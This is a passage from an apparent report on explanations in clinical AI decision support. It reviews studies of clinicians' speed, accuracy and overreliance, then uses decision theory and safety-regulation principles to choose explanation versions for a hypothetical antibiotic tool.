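Two differences were statistically significant. With the explanation, clinicians took longer when they disagreed than when they agreed (84 seconds against 38, p < 0.001). When they agreed, they were faster with the explanation than without it (38 seconds against 48, p = 0.04). When they disagreed, they took longer with the explanation than without it (84 seconds against 61), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.17), so the experiment does not establish that explanations slow clinicians down when they disagree.

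The effects also differ in size. Among cases with explanations, a randomly chosen disagreeing decision would be slower than a randomly chosen agreeing one about 75% of the time. The equivalent figure for the speed-up among agreeing clinicians is 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Wysocki and colleagues found no significant difference in total time between the two halves of the experiment (p = 0.846). However, the breakdown suggests that clinicians may have spent less time where the explanation confirmed their view and more where it didn't. The researchers see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreement, but a possible benefit in the slower disagreement, because pausing to think can reduce automation bias.

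The pattern may have other causes. All participants saw the explanations in the second half, when they already knew the layout and may have been losing interest. The researchers had allowed about 30 minutes for the questionnaire, but nine participants finished in under 15 and spent less than six minutes on all ten patients. Clinicians also tend to disagree with a tool in harder cases, which take longer whatever the screen shows.

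In each half, the tool wrongly recommended discharging one patient who needed admission after recent chemotherapy, because it considered only COVID-19. Fifteen of the 23 clinicians followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The patients were different, so this is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Thirteen participants said the explanations made no difference to their understanding of when and why the tool was wrong, and 17% said they understood this less well than before.

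### When a time saving is false

Clinicians can save time by understanding the advice sooner or by checking it less, and measuring time alone can't distinguish the two. In a 2022 experiment that illustrates the problem, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. In half the design, the explanation was a set of boxes marking the important areas of the X-ray, and in the other half it was a comparison image, a typical X-ray of the diagnosis that the AI had suggested.

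| | Marked regions | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, the marked regions were better on both standards, since physicians were faster and more often correct. When it was wrong, physicians were still faster with the marked regions, but about three quarters of their diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The small difference in accuracy there was not significant. Nor did the researchers detect any difference in time between right and wrong advice, which suggests that physicians seldom noticed anything amiss. (No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better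 than none.)

To investigate the faster decisions, the researchers devised a measure they call "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It divides the degree to which the physician's final diagnosis matches the AI's advice, or departs from it, by the number of seconds spent on the advice. In a simplified example, a physician who adopts the advice completely after 10 seconds scores 100/10 = 10, and one who does so after 50 seconds scores 2. Complete rejection after 10 seconds scores −10. A score near zero means that the physician took a long time, whatever the decision.

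Simple trust was higher with the marked regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. At least part of the time saving therefore came from physicians accepting the advice sooner regardless of its quality. They seemed unaware of this, since the kind of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis.

The name "reliance without verification" is slightly too strong for this measure. These physicians had already looked at the X-ray, so one who had reached the same diagnosis as the AI could reasonably agree in two seconds. Fast agreement is more worrying when the advice is wrong, though even then the physician may have made the same mistake independently. Recording an unaided diagnosis first, as in the fetal ultrasound study, would distinguish independent agreement from reliance on the AI.

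The designer has to look at time and accuracy separately, because the time spent per correct decision can fall even when people make more mistakes, if they also work faster. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent about 83 seconds on the advice for each correct diagnosis with the marked regions and 90 with the comparison image. The marked regions were more efficient by that ratio, although fewer of the diagnoses made with them were correct.

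The Dutch medication reviews raise the same doubt over a longer period. Three teams, each of one physician and one pharmacist, carried out 150 reviews over a year. The average time fell from 20.4 minutes in the first quarter of the reviews to 9.8 in the last, and the fall remained after Meulendijk and colleagues adjusted for the number of diseases, drugs and recommendations per patient. Practice is the obvious reason, and if that is right, short experiments with first-time users overstate how much time a tool takes in regular use. But the teams ignored 53% of the system's recommendations and followed only 16%, and nobody measured whether the faster reviews were as good as the slower ones.

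To find out why doctors are faster with an explanation, a designer can include wrong advice in the timed cases. If the explanation is clearer, doctors should catch at least as many errors as before, and they will usually slow down when they meet one. If they catch fewer errors and work equally fast on right and wrong advice, they are saving time by checking less.

### From one case to a working day

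Short delays for individual patients add up over a shift. If each explanation takes 20 extra seconds and a doctor gets 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift, the explanations take 60 × 20 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, which is about 4% of the shift.

The sum assumes the same extra time for every alert, but the CORONET experiment suggests that the time varies. Its clinicians were 10 seconds faster with the explanation when they agreed with the recommendation and 23 seconds slower when they disagreed. As a rough illustration, treating those medians as averages and ignoring the uncertainty about the second figure, a doctor who disagreed with 12 of 60 recommendations would save about three minutes over the shift, while one who disagreed with 24 would lose about three. Whether the same explanation saves time could therefore vary between departments, depending on how often doctors disagree with the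 recommendations.

The sum also assumes that the doctor keeps reading the explanations. Doctors who see too many warnings, especially irrelevant ones, tend to start ignoring them, which is called alert fatigue. If a doctor skips half of the 60 explanations, the reading time falls to 10 minutes, but she may have skipped the one that would have exposed an error. An unnecessary explanation in the morning can therefore contribute to a missed warning in the afternoon, and timing either alert on its own would not reveal this effect.

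*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 emergency department trial of 1,138 patients, published in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a large hospital could consult SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, while a parallel unit worked without it. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, although reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and a reduction of 9.4 minutes in consultation cycles was not significant (p = 0.077).

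Doctors also opened the tool less often as their shifts went on. The odds of opening it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that decline were steady, a doctor who opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have less time for an optional tool because they are handing patients over or working through a crowded waiting room. The odds of doctors using the tool were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for cases where they expected it to help. The trial measured use of the whole system, not of its explanations. Still, if a tired doctor won't open a tool that is nearly always appropriate, she is unlikely to press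 a button for more detail about its reasons.

Explanations can also move work to another part of the day. A doctor who saves ten seconds at the screen may lose them later when a patient asks why she chose this drug. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), a study published in *Human Factors* in April, examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency across diagnosis and treatment, as well as their accuracy, perceptions and workflow fit. This scope is more useful to a hospital than measuring only the seconds a clinician spends on one screen.

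### Timing the antibiotic tool

The vignette experiment on false allergies can provide the first timings with little extra work. The software should record when the recommendation appears, when the doctor opens the allergy record or questions the patient, and when she prescribes. The designer can then compare the times with and without the recorded reaction, separately for real allergies, false allergies and patients with no recorded allergy. A few ratings of mental effort at the end would show whether doctors found the longer note tiring even if it did not slow them down.

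Most of the time an explanation takes may be spent away from the screen. Suppose a doctor sees 60 recommendations over several shifts, and six of the patients have a penicillin allergy on record. Reading the explanation's line about the reaction takes three seconds per patient, or 18 seconds in all. Asking those six patients what happened takes a minute each, or six minutes in all. A log of reading time would leave out those six minutes. The designer should not try to eliminate them, though, because the line can help correct a false allergy record only if the doctor asks.

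Vignettes cannot show how doctors use the tool late in a night shift. Once it is in use, the hospital should track how long doctors take to prescribe after a recommendation and how often they question a recorded allergy, and compare both across the hours of the shift. If both fall steadily through the night while the mix of patients stays the same, doctors have probably stopped reading the note, and the experiment will have underestimated the error rate for the patients who arrive last.

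## Setting the balance for a use case

Experiments can measure how often doctors decide correctly with each version of an explanation and how long they take, but these results don't determine which version to use. If a longer version prevents more errors but keeps more patients waiting, someone has to decide how much waiting is acceptable to prevent an error. Designers can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to make that judgment explicit.

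### What an explanation can be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility, which is a score for each action in each state. For the antibiotic tool, the actions are the drugs, and the states include whether the woman's allergy is real. An explanation then has three values:

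- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from information about the individual case. It is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who has all that information, minus the score of one who knows only how common each state is.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions without the explanation do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the effect on real people, meaning their average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

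The experiments described earlier measure the behavioural value. The other two values indicate how much improvement is possible, and a researcher can estimate them before showing anyone an explanation.

Guo and colleagues do this for the decision to perform a biopsy, using a public set of hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. An ideal reasoner with the patient's data scores about 0.12 higher than one who knows only how common the disease is, an improvement of roughly a quarter, so an explanation could help. They tested SHAP, a similar attribution method called LIME, similar cases and counterfactuals. Without the patient's data, all four provided much less of this improvement than the data did, so a doctor would still have to look at the data.

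They also reanalysed two experiments outside medicine. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the content of the highlights may account for only part of the gain. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Their own answers already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, which changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. A hospital could therefore start by recording how doctors respond to the advice without explanations. If they already catch nearly every false allergy, adding a line about the recorded reaction can improve their accuracy only slightly.

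The framework also leads to a proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and its prediction. The software computes the explanation from those inputs and that prediction, so for any given pair there is only one possible explanation, and the reasoner could work it out herself. Seeing it leaves her probability for each state unchanged, and therefore also her best action and her expected score. If X is the inputs, Ŷ the prediction, Z the explanation and R the ideal reasoner's expected score, then:

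R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing to the inputs. An ideal doctor would not need the antibiotic tool, because she would already know how every combination of severity, allergies and culture results relates to the success of each drug.

Doctors don't have time to read the whole record. An explanation computed from information a doctor already has can help only because her attention and ability to calculate are limited. It has to save her work or direct her to something she would have missed, and it does neither very well if reading it takes longer than checking the record.

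The proof does not cover facts that the doctor lacks. The tool's validation data are not in the woman's record, and the doctor could not infer from the case that the developers excluded patients with weakened immune systems. Such a fact can be useful even though it is the same for every patient. As Guo and colleagues point out, a summary of the model's accuracy may carry little information about the case but still lead people to make better use of what they know privately. A doctor who learns that the tool performs poorly in some group of patients may pay more attention to what she sees at the bedside.

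The utilities in this framework depend on the action and the state but not on how long the decision took. An older method includes the delay. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe Vista, software that NASA's Mission Control began using in 1993 to help engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. An engineer who noticed a fault during a burn had to decide quickly whether to stop, since continuing could destroy the engine and stopping too early could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed.

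Horvitz and Barry define the net value of an extra item on the screen as the expected utility of the decision with the item, after the delay for reading it, minus the expected utility without the item or the delay. An item that would not change the decision has no value, and its net value is negative if the delay does harm. They also replace the ideal reasoner with a model of what an engineer at a given level of training would probably do. Expert trainers built these models by deleting from the full model the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. A hospital can avoid that work by testing and timing its own doctors.

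### Three rules for choosing a version

Suppose that a hospital has several versions of an explanation and has measured accuracy and time for each. The simplest way to combine the two measures is a weighted sum:

score = 100 × accuracy − c × seconds

Accuracy is the percentage of decisions that are correct, so the first term is in percentage points. The weight c is the number of percentage points of accuracy the hospital would give up to save one second per decision. The hospital chooses the version with the highest score.

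Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons not to rely on such a sum when some requirement is non-negotiable. They write about training machine-learning models, but their reasons apply here too. The first is that the best permitted option may not score highest at any weight. For example, suppose three versions take 5, 20 and 75 seconds to read and give 80%, 81% and 87% accuracy. The 5-second version scores highest if c is above 0.1, and the 75-second version does if c is below 0.1. The 20-second version never scores highest, although it is the most accurate one that a doctor with 30 seconds could read.

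Ramirez and colleagues also object that the weight has no meaning on its own, and that a value that works for one task may fail for another. In one of their examples, finding a weight that met a single requirement took seven complete training runs. Changing the weight can also relax the requirement without anyone noticing, because the change looks like routine tuning. They don't object to a weighted sum for soft preferences, where no particular level is essential.

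Alternatively, the hospital can set a standard, such as 85% accuracy, and choose the fastest version that meets it. This avoids having to choose c, and may be adequate where the profession already agrees on a standard. But the rule ignores any improvement beyond the standard. The hospital would choose a version that gives 85% accuracy in 20 seconds over one that gives 90% in 22 seconds, which few doctors would want.

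The best general rule seems to be a minimum followed by the sum:

maximise 100 × accuracy − c × seconds, among versions that contain the minimum content and fit the time window

An explanation must include the minimum content identified by the omission test and fit within the time window set by the use case description. A version that fails either condition is ruled out, whatever its score. The weight is suited to deciding how much to show beyond that minimum, and is used only for that.

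Safety regulation offers a precedent for combining fixed limits on risk with cost-benefit analysis. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, argues that fixed limits often rest on worst cases and can bring benefits at disproportionate cost, while cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper bound on risk. HSE therefore uses both. It suggests a limit of about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Above that limit, it would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the activity can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below the limit, it weighs costs against benefits.

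### The rule applied to the antibiotic tool

All the numbers in this example are invented. The tool's advice is right in 80% of cases, and doctors then decide correctly 95% of the time with every version of the explanation. The versions differ only when the advice is wrong:

| Version | Time | Correct when the advice is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drug name only | 5 seconds | 20% | 80% |
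| B: minimum content | 20 seconds | 45% | 85% |
| C: minimum content plus full reasoning | 75 seconds | 55% | 87% |

The overall accuracy of B, for instance, is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 45% = 85%. The scores then depend on c, which is higher where time is scarcer:

| Setting | c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case conference, where a team discusses a difficult patient | 0.02 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
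| Ward round | 0.05 | 79.75 | 84.0 | 83.25 |
| Emergency department | 0.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 49.5 |

C is the best version for the case conference, and B is the best for the ward round. In the emergency department, A has the highest score, 2.5 points above B, but it lacks the minimum content. If the doctor has 30 seconds, C takes too long to read and the hospital should use B. If she has only 15 seconds, B also takes too long, and no version qualifies.

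Setting two scores equal gives the value of c at which the winner changes. B scores higher than A when 85 − 20c > 80 − 5c, or when c is below 5/15 (0.333). C scores higher than B when 87 − 75c > 85 − 20c, or when c is below 2/55 (about 0.036). B therefore has the highest score when c is between 0.036 and 0.333. A hospital that is confident its c lies well inside this wide range does not need a more exact figure.

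The choice between B and C at the case conference is less certain. C is the better choice there only if doctors who use it correct at least 50.5% of wrong advice, and the estimate of 55% might easily be too high. An experiment would need about 390 decisions with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 45% and 55%. If the hospital can't run a study that large, B is a reasonable choice, since it is at most slightly worse and takes a quarter of the time.

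The score uses the mean time, including any checking that the explanation prompts, but the time window applies to each patient separately. If B takes 20 seconds on average but one doctor in ten needs 40, B does not reliably fit a 30-second window.

### Why accuracy has to come from the setting of use

The example assumes that each version is equally accurate in all three settings, which is unlikely. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people recruited online choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following logical rules. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation and explanation at once, and others only after giving their own answer. Without time pressure, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or overreliance. With timers on the screen, people who saw the advice at once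 were faster and about as accurate as those who saw it later, but they followed wrong or second-best advice more often.

The participants were not clinicians, but time pressure probably affects doctors too. Suppose that doctors in the emergency department only skim B and correct 30% of wrong advice instead of 45%. B's overall accuracy then falls to 82%, and B beats A only when c is below 0.133. A designer who had tested B only on doctors who weren't rushed would have overestimated its value in the emergency department.

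Part of the reason may be that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because checking an explanation was much less work than solving a hard maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

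This suggests that shortening an explanation can sometimes make it both more efficient and more effective, because a doctor may read four lines but skip a page that contains them. It also suggests that the minimum content will work best when it is easier to use than the record itself.

There is also a theoretical reason why additional information can do harm. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study a sender who wants a reader to make good decisions. The reader wants this too, but she also wants to save effort and may ignore some of the information. If there are only two possible states, the sender should always provide everything. With three or more, the reader has to choose which distinctions to learn about, and the sender can sometimes improve her decisions by leaving out some information so that she concentrates on the rest.

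A doctor choosing an antibiotic has to consider whether the allergy is real, how severe the pneumonia is and which bacteria might be resistant, so there are well over two states. The proof shows only that full reasoning could lead to worse decisions than the minimum content. A hospital also shouldn't copy the optimal policy too literally, because in one of the paper's examples a teacher does best by presenting some true or false answers as uncertain, and no hospital could justify doing that to its doctors.

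A hospital will rarely find the figures it needs in published studies. In *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) reviewed 62 studies and found a lack of research on usability in real settings.

### Choosing the weight on time

The weight c is easier to judge when expressed as the amount of a doctor's time worth spending to prevent one wrong decision, which is 100/c seconds. This is about 83 minutes at c = 0.02, 33 minutes at c = 0.05, and 3 minutes at c = 0.5.

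A hospital can compare those figures with the time each version takes. Moving from A to B adds 15 seconds per patient and prevents five errors per 100 patients, so each error prevented takes 1,500/5 = 300 seconds. Moving from B to C takes 5,500/2 = 2,750 seconds per error prevented, about 46 minutes. The trial protocol *Health dialogue intervention versus opportunistic screening in primary care* includes plans to report a similar measure for a medical intervention, the "time needed to treat". This can mean either the clinician time needed to improve the outcome for one person or the share of all available clinician time that the intervention would take up. The share is a useful check on an explanation that appears hundreds of times a day.

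The weight c should reflect what the doctor would otherwise do with the time, since salary is a poor guide to what that time is worth. An extra minute on a ward round may delay lunch, but in a crowded emergency department it may delay treatment for someone with a heart attack, and c then has to include the harm to that patient.

British safety law suggests a cautious way to set the weight. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, this means they must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which is a stricter test than simply balancing costs against benefits. The greater the risk, the greater the disproportion needed to justify leaving a measure out, but HSE gives no formula for it.

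Suppose the emergency department accepts this principle and decides to spend up to 600 seconds, three times its first figure, to prevent a wrong prescription. Then c falls from 0.5 to 0.167, and B scores 81.7 while A scores 79.2.

However, the principle fits an emergency department less well than a factory. An employer who buys a guard for a machine gives up money to make workers safer, but a doctor who reads a longer explanation may be giving up time that would have made another patient safer, so erring towards the longer explanation is not clearly the cautious choice. The multiplier makes sense where the time would otherwise go to paperwork or convenience, but not where c already consists mostly of harm to waiting patients.

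### Is a fixed minimum justified?

At c = 0.5, the drug name alone scores 2.5 points higher than the minimum content, but the rule still excludes it. If the score included everything that matters, this exclusion would make patients worse off overall. Anyone who defends the minimum therefore has to show that the score omits something that matters, or that there is a reason to overrule the score.

Most obviously, the score leaves out how serious each error is. Some of the errors that the minimum content prevents may be unusually serious, such as relying on the tool for a patient unlike any in its validation. B prevents five more errors per 100 patients than A, but its extra 15 seconds lower its score by 7.5 points. If those errors do more than 1.5 times as much harm as the typical error the hospital had in mind when it set c, weighting errors by severity would put B ahead of A even without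 the rule.

The score also covers only the present decision. If nobody questions a false allergy tonight, it stays on the record and affects treatment of the woman's next infection. Doctors who see the tool's reasons can report its faults to the vendor, and they can answer a patient who asks why she is getting one drug instead of another. In principle a hospital could measure all this and include it in the score. Until then, the minimum stands in for the harms and benefits left out.

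Even if the score were complete, a requirement would still be easier to check than a weight, because anyone can see whether the recorded reaction is on the screen. If a vendor under pressure to make its tool faster raised c from 0.3 to 0.5, the line could disappear without anyone openly deciding to remove it. Ramirez and colleagues make this objection to fixed weights, and it seems stronger for a hospital than for a research group, since the people who set the weight may work for another company.

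Fairness is harder to express in a score. Version A saves seconds on every patient, but its additional errors fall on the few whose records are wrong or who differ from the patients in the validation. HSE says its fixed limits rest on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Someone who accepts this would keep the minimum even if dropping it gave a better total score. But patients in the waiting room can claim the same right, so in an emergency fairness does not determine whether to keep the minimum.

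The main argument against a fixed minimum is that it tends to grow. A cautious committee applying the omission test can imagine many errors and add a line for each. Every added line takes time to read and takes attention from the others. The minimum must therefore depend on the patient, as it does when the tool shows kidney function only for drugs that require it. Similarly, Horvitz and Barry's system could keep a stable core of information on the screen and add more only when it would improve the expected decision.

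The minimum mostly stands in for harms that hospitals do not measure, and it guards against changes that nobody notices. Those are good reasons to have a minimum by default, but not to ignore a score that clearly conflicts with it, because the score may have revealed a mistake. The hospital should check whether c is plausible, since 200 seconds is very little time to allow for preventing a wrong prescription. It should also check whether the accuracy figures come from the emergency department and whether each required item still passes the omission test there.

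If A is still clearly ahead after these checks, the doctor probably does not have time to review the advice at all. Showing only the drug name and relying on her to catch the errors would be the worst response. The hospital should treat this as a case where no version fits.

### When no version fits

A lacks the minimum content, and B and C take longer than the 15 seconds available. A better layout may bring B under the limit and is worth trying first. If that fails, the hospital has four options.

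It can inform the doctor earlier. Training can cover facts that are the same for every patient, such as which groups the developers excluded, as long as doctors remember them. Horvitz and Barry suggested using their calculations to teach operators which information matters most before they face a crisis. Doctors can sometimes learn facts about the individual patient earlier too. A triage nurse could ask the woman about her penicillin reaction, so the doctor would know the answer before opening the tool. This would still take a minute of the nurse's time, but it may come at a point when less depends on it.

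The hospital can also narrow the tool's scope. If the tool advised only on patients with no recorded penicillin allergy, there would be no recorded reaction to show and perhaps little else to read. HSE similarly lets an activity above the limit continue if someone modifies it enough to reduce the risk. But patients with a recorded allergy, for whom the choice of drug is harder, would get no help from the tool.

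A third option is to rely on regulated validation, as the FDA does for time-critical software. The hospital then needs evidence that patients do well when doctors follow the tool without checking it. In the invented example, doctors who see only the drug name reject four of the 80 right recommendations and correct four of the 20 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 80%, the same as if they always followed the tool. Because the tool is wrong for one patient in five, the hospital would need a better one before it could defend this option.

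Finally, the hospital can withhold the advice. This is the right choice if doctors do better alone than with a bare recommendation. Including a group without the tool in the vignette experiment would show whether they do. The tool could also withhold advice selectively. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which software predicting reoffending showed its recommendation only when the software was more likely than the person to be right, and decisions improved. The antibiotic tool might offer no advice when its choice depends on an allergy with no recorded reaction.

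Selective advice needs its own test, however. In the alien experiment, among people without time pressure, those who saw immediate advice on only some puzzles were more likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw it on every puzzle. The difference was not significant under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already higher. Doctors must also be able to tell whether advice is missing by design or because of a software fault.

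The best option depends on where the problem lies. Informing the doctor earlier works if someone knows the facts by then, and narrowing the scope works if the software can identify the risky patients. Relying on validation requires a tool that is clearly better than the doctors who use it. If none of these conditions holds, the hospital should not show the advice in that setting.

### When to set the balance again

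HSE reviews its decisions after a suitable interval, because knowledge, technology and expectations change. The balance for an explanation may need more frequent attention, since a software update can alter it overnight. Several kinds of change call for a new calculation:

| Change | What it may alter |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | How often the advice is right, and which errors it makes |
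| The hospital corrects its allergy records | How many false allergies there are to catch |
| Guidelines or local resistance change | The recommended drugs, and with them the minimum content |
| Staffing or patient numbers change | The time window and c |
| Doctors gain experience, or a new group arrives | Reading time, and how often doctors catch errors |
| Another department starts using the tool | Everything, because this is a new use case |

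Improving the tool can also change which explanation is best. Suppose an update makes the antibiotic tool right in 95% of cases and doctors respond to right and wrong advice as before. With fewer errors to catch, B is only 1.25 points more accurate than A, and C only 0.5 points more accurate than B. The switching point between A and B falls from 0.333 to 0.083, and the one between B and C falls from 0.036 to 0.009. At the case conference, where c is 0.02, the best choice therefore changes from C to the shorter B.

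To make such reviews possible, the hospital should keep a dated record of the versions it compared, the accuracy and time of each, the value of c and who approved it. If someone later proposes removing the line about the recorded reaction to save three seconds, the committee can see which errors that line was meant to prevent.

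## Presenting the required information in less time

In the hypothetical emergency department, version B of the explanation contains everything the doctor must know, but it takes 20 seconds and she may have only 15. The hospital can first try to help her take in the same facts faster by changing their format, wording, order or timing, or how many are behind a button. Any of these changes can also save time by getting doctors to agree without checking, so each needs a test that includes cases where the advice is wrong.

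### Format

Chu, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) compared four layouts in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients whose lung disease might be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. For each patient, the doctor read the case for up to 90 seconds, saw a conversational AI's diagnosis with an explanation, and chose one of three answers. The AI gave wrong suggestions more often in half of the cases.

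| | Decision tree | Table | Highlighted text | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, more reliable AI | 79 seconds | 85 seconds | 87 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Time, less reliable AI | 107 seconds | 91 seconds | 96 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Mental load (lower is easier) | 6.87 | 7.34 | 7.92 | 8.35 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.02 | 4.17 | 3.53 |
| Correct diagnoses | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 95.5% |

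Flowcharts were significantly slower than every other format with either AI, and decision trees imposed a significantly lower mental load than the rest. The tree was the fastest format with the more reliable AI, but it took 28 seconds longer with the less reliable one, while the table took only 6 seconds longer. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors may have spent the extra time verifying the advice, which would be welcome, but a tree with a wrong branch may instead be hard to follow. A department with a fixed time window might prefer the table because its time is more predictable.

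Each doctor used all four formats, so differences in reading speed between doctors largely cancel out. That made 22 doctors enough to detect differences of 10 or 20 seconds, but they were far too few to compare accuracy. The percentages correspond to 6 errors in 220 decisions with the tree and 10 with the flowchart. If that difference were real, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 decisions with each format to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Doctors were also right 95.5% of the time with the less reliable AI, which left little room for any explanation to improve accuracy. The experiment is some evidence for avoiding flowcharts when time is short, but it does not show that the four formats are equally safe.

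A format can also fail because people don't know how to read it. Several of the cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found the axis labels and units of the SHAP charts unclear, and one didn't know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation solved this, so training may remove the problem. Text needs less introduction. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested text and charts on members of the public and medical students, and found that format often affected how well they felt they understood an explanation, and how much they trusted it, more than content did.

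Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect these failures. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, eight doctors chose highlighted text as their favourite and only five chose the tree, although the tree took less mental effort. It is better to ask a few doctors to read the display aloud and say what they would do next.

The best format may also be simpler than the designer expects. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that assumed clinicians would need SHAP or a similar method to use a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians relied on a plain graph of the predictions for successive five-second windows and still felt able to disagree with the system. For example, they judged one infant's risk to be low when the system put it at 76%. The doxycycline note contains only one reason and three facts, so a few short lines will probably work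 as well as any diagram.

### Wording

A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy on record +0.52" can see that the allergy mattered, but she has to work out what it changed. She can skip that step if the explanation is "Doxycycline instead of amoxicillin: penicillin allergy on record".

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three ways of presenting a tool's advice to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on vignettes before and after seeing the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Participants accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. The mean usability score was 60 out of 100 for the result alone, 69 with the plot, and 73 with the plot and explanation, and they did not find the version with both more cumbersome.

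However, the study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the accepted advice was right. It measured acceptance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the tool's, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it completely. Among the senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the result alone and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. If one of them planned to order 2 units of blood and the tool advised 6, a weight of 0.34 would take her to about 3.4 units, and 0.73 to about 4.9. The larger change would bring her closer to the right amount if the patient needs 6 units, but further from it if the patient needs 2.

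The clinical explanation also always came with the SHAP plot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text works as well alone.

Wording is most likely to become misleading when someone shortens it. "Cultures from other hospitals not available" could become "No outside cultures", which a doctor might take to mean that nobody took any. "Penicillin allergy on record" could become "penicillin-allergic", which presents an entry in the record as a fact about the patient. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes the same danger in AI summaries for handovers between shifts. If the summary omits the uncertainty and the alternatives the first team set aside, the next team may treat a provisional diagnosis as settled. A simple check is to show the shortened line to doctors who have not seen the long one and ask them what it means.

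### Order and timing

A doctor in a hurry may read only the first line or two, so the recorded reaction belongs directly after the allergy, above the missing cultures. It might also belong above the name of the drug. Swaroop and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to start from the first information they see and, under time pressure, stop adjusting away from it sooner. But a doctor who wants to know which drug to prescribe may skip anything placed before it. The designer can test both orders by swapping the lines for half of the doctors. If each group catches mainly the errors that its top line exposes, neither group is reading to the end.

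The larger question of timing is whether doctors should see the advice before or after forming their own view. Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy and time under pressure in their alien experiments, presented at a conference in March 2024. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and the task required no clinical knowledge.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. In the timed blocks, people who saw the AI's advice at once took 39 seconds per puzzle, and those who had to answer before seeing it took 56. When the advice was wrong or second-best, the first group gave the same answer as the AI 56% of the time and the second group 42%. This difference was not significant, but the larger second experiment did find a significant one. Many participants in the first experiment also kept hurrying after the timers were gone.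 If doctors do the same, they may not go back to checking carefully when a rush ends.

Other work suggests that answering first is only a partial safeguard. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible skin cancers before seeing an AI's prediction. Their overall accuracy rose from 53% to 67% once they saw it, but the group's accuracy fell on every case where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment supports answering first, since seeing the advice first seemed to make more physicians deferential. Greengrass argues that the same recommendation can help a clinician deliberate or make her stop thinking too early, depending partly on when it appears, but offers this as a framework to test.

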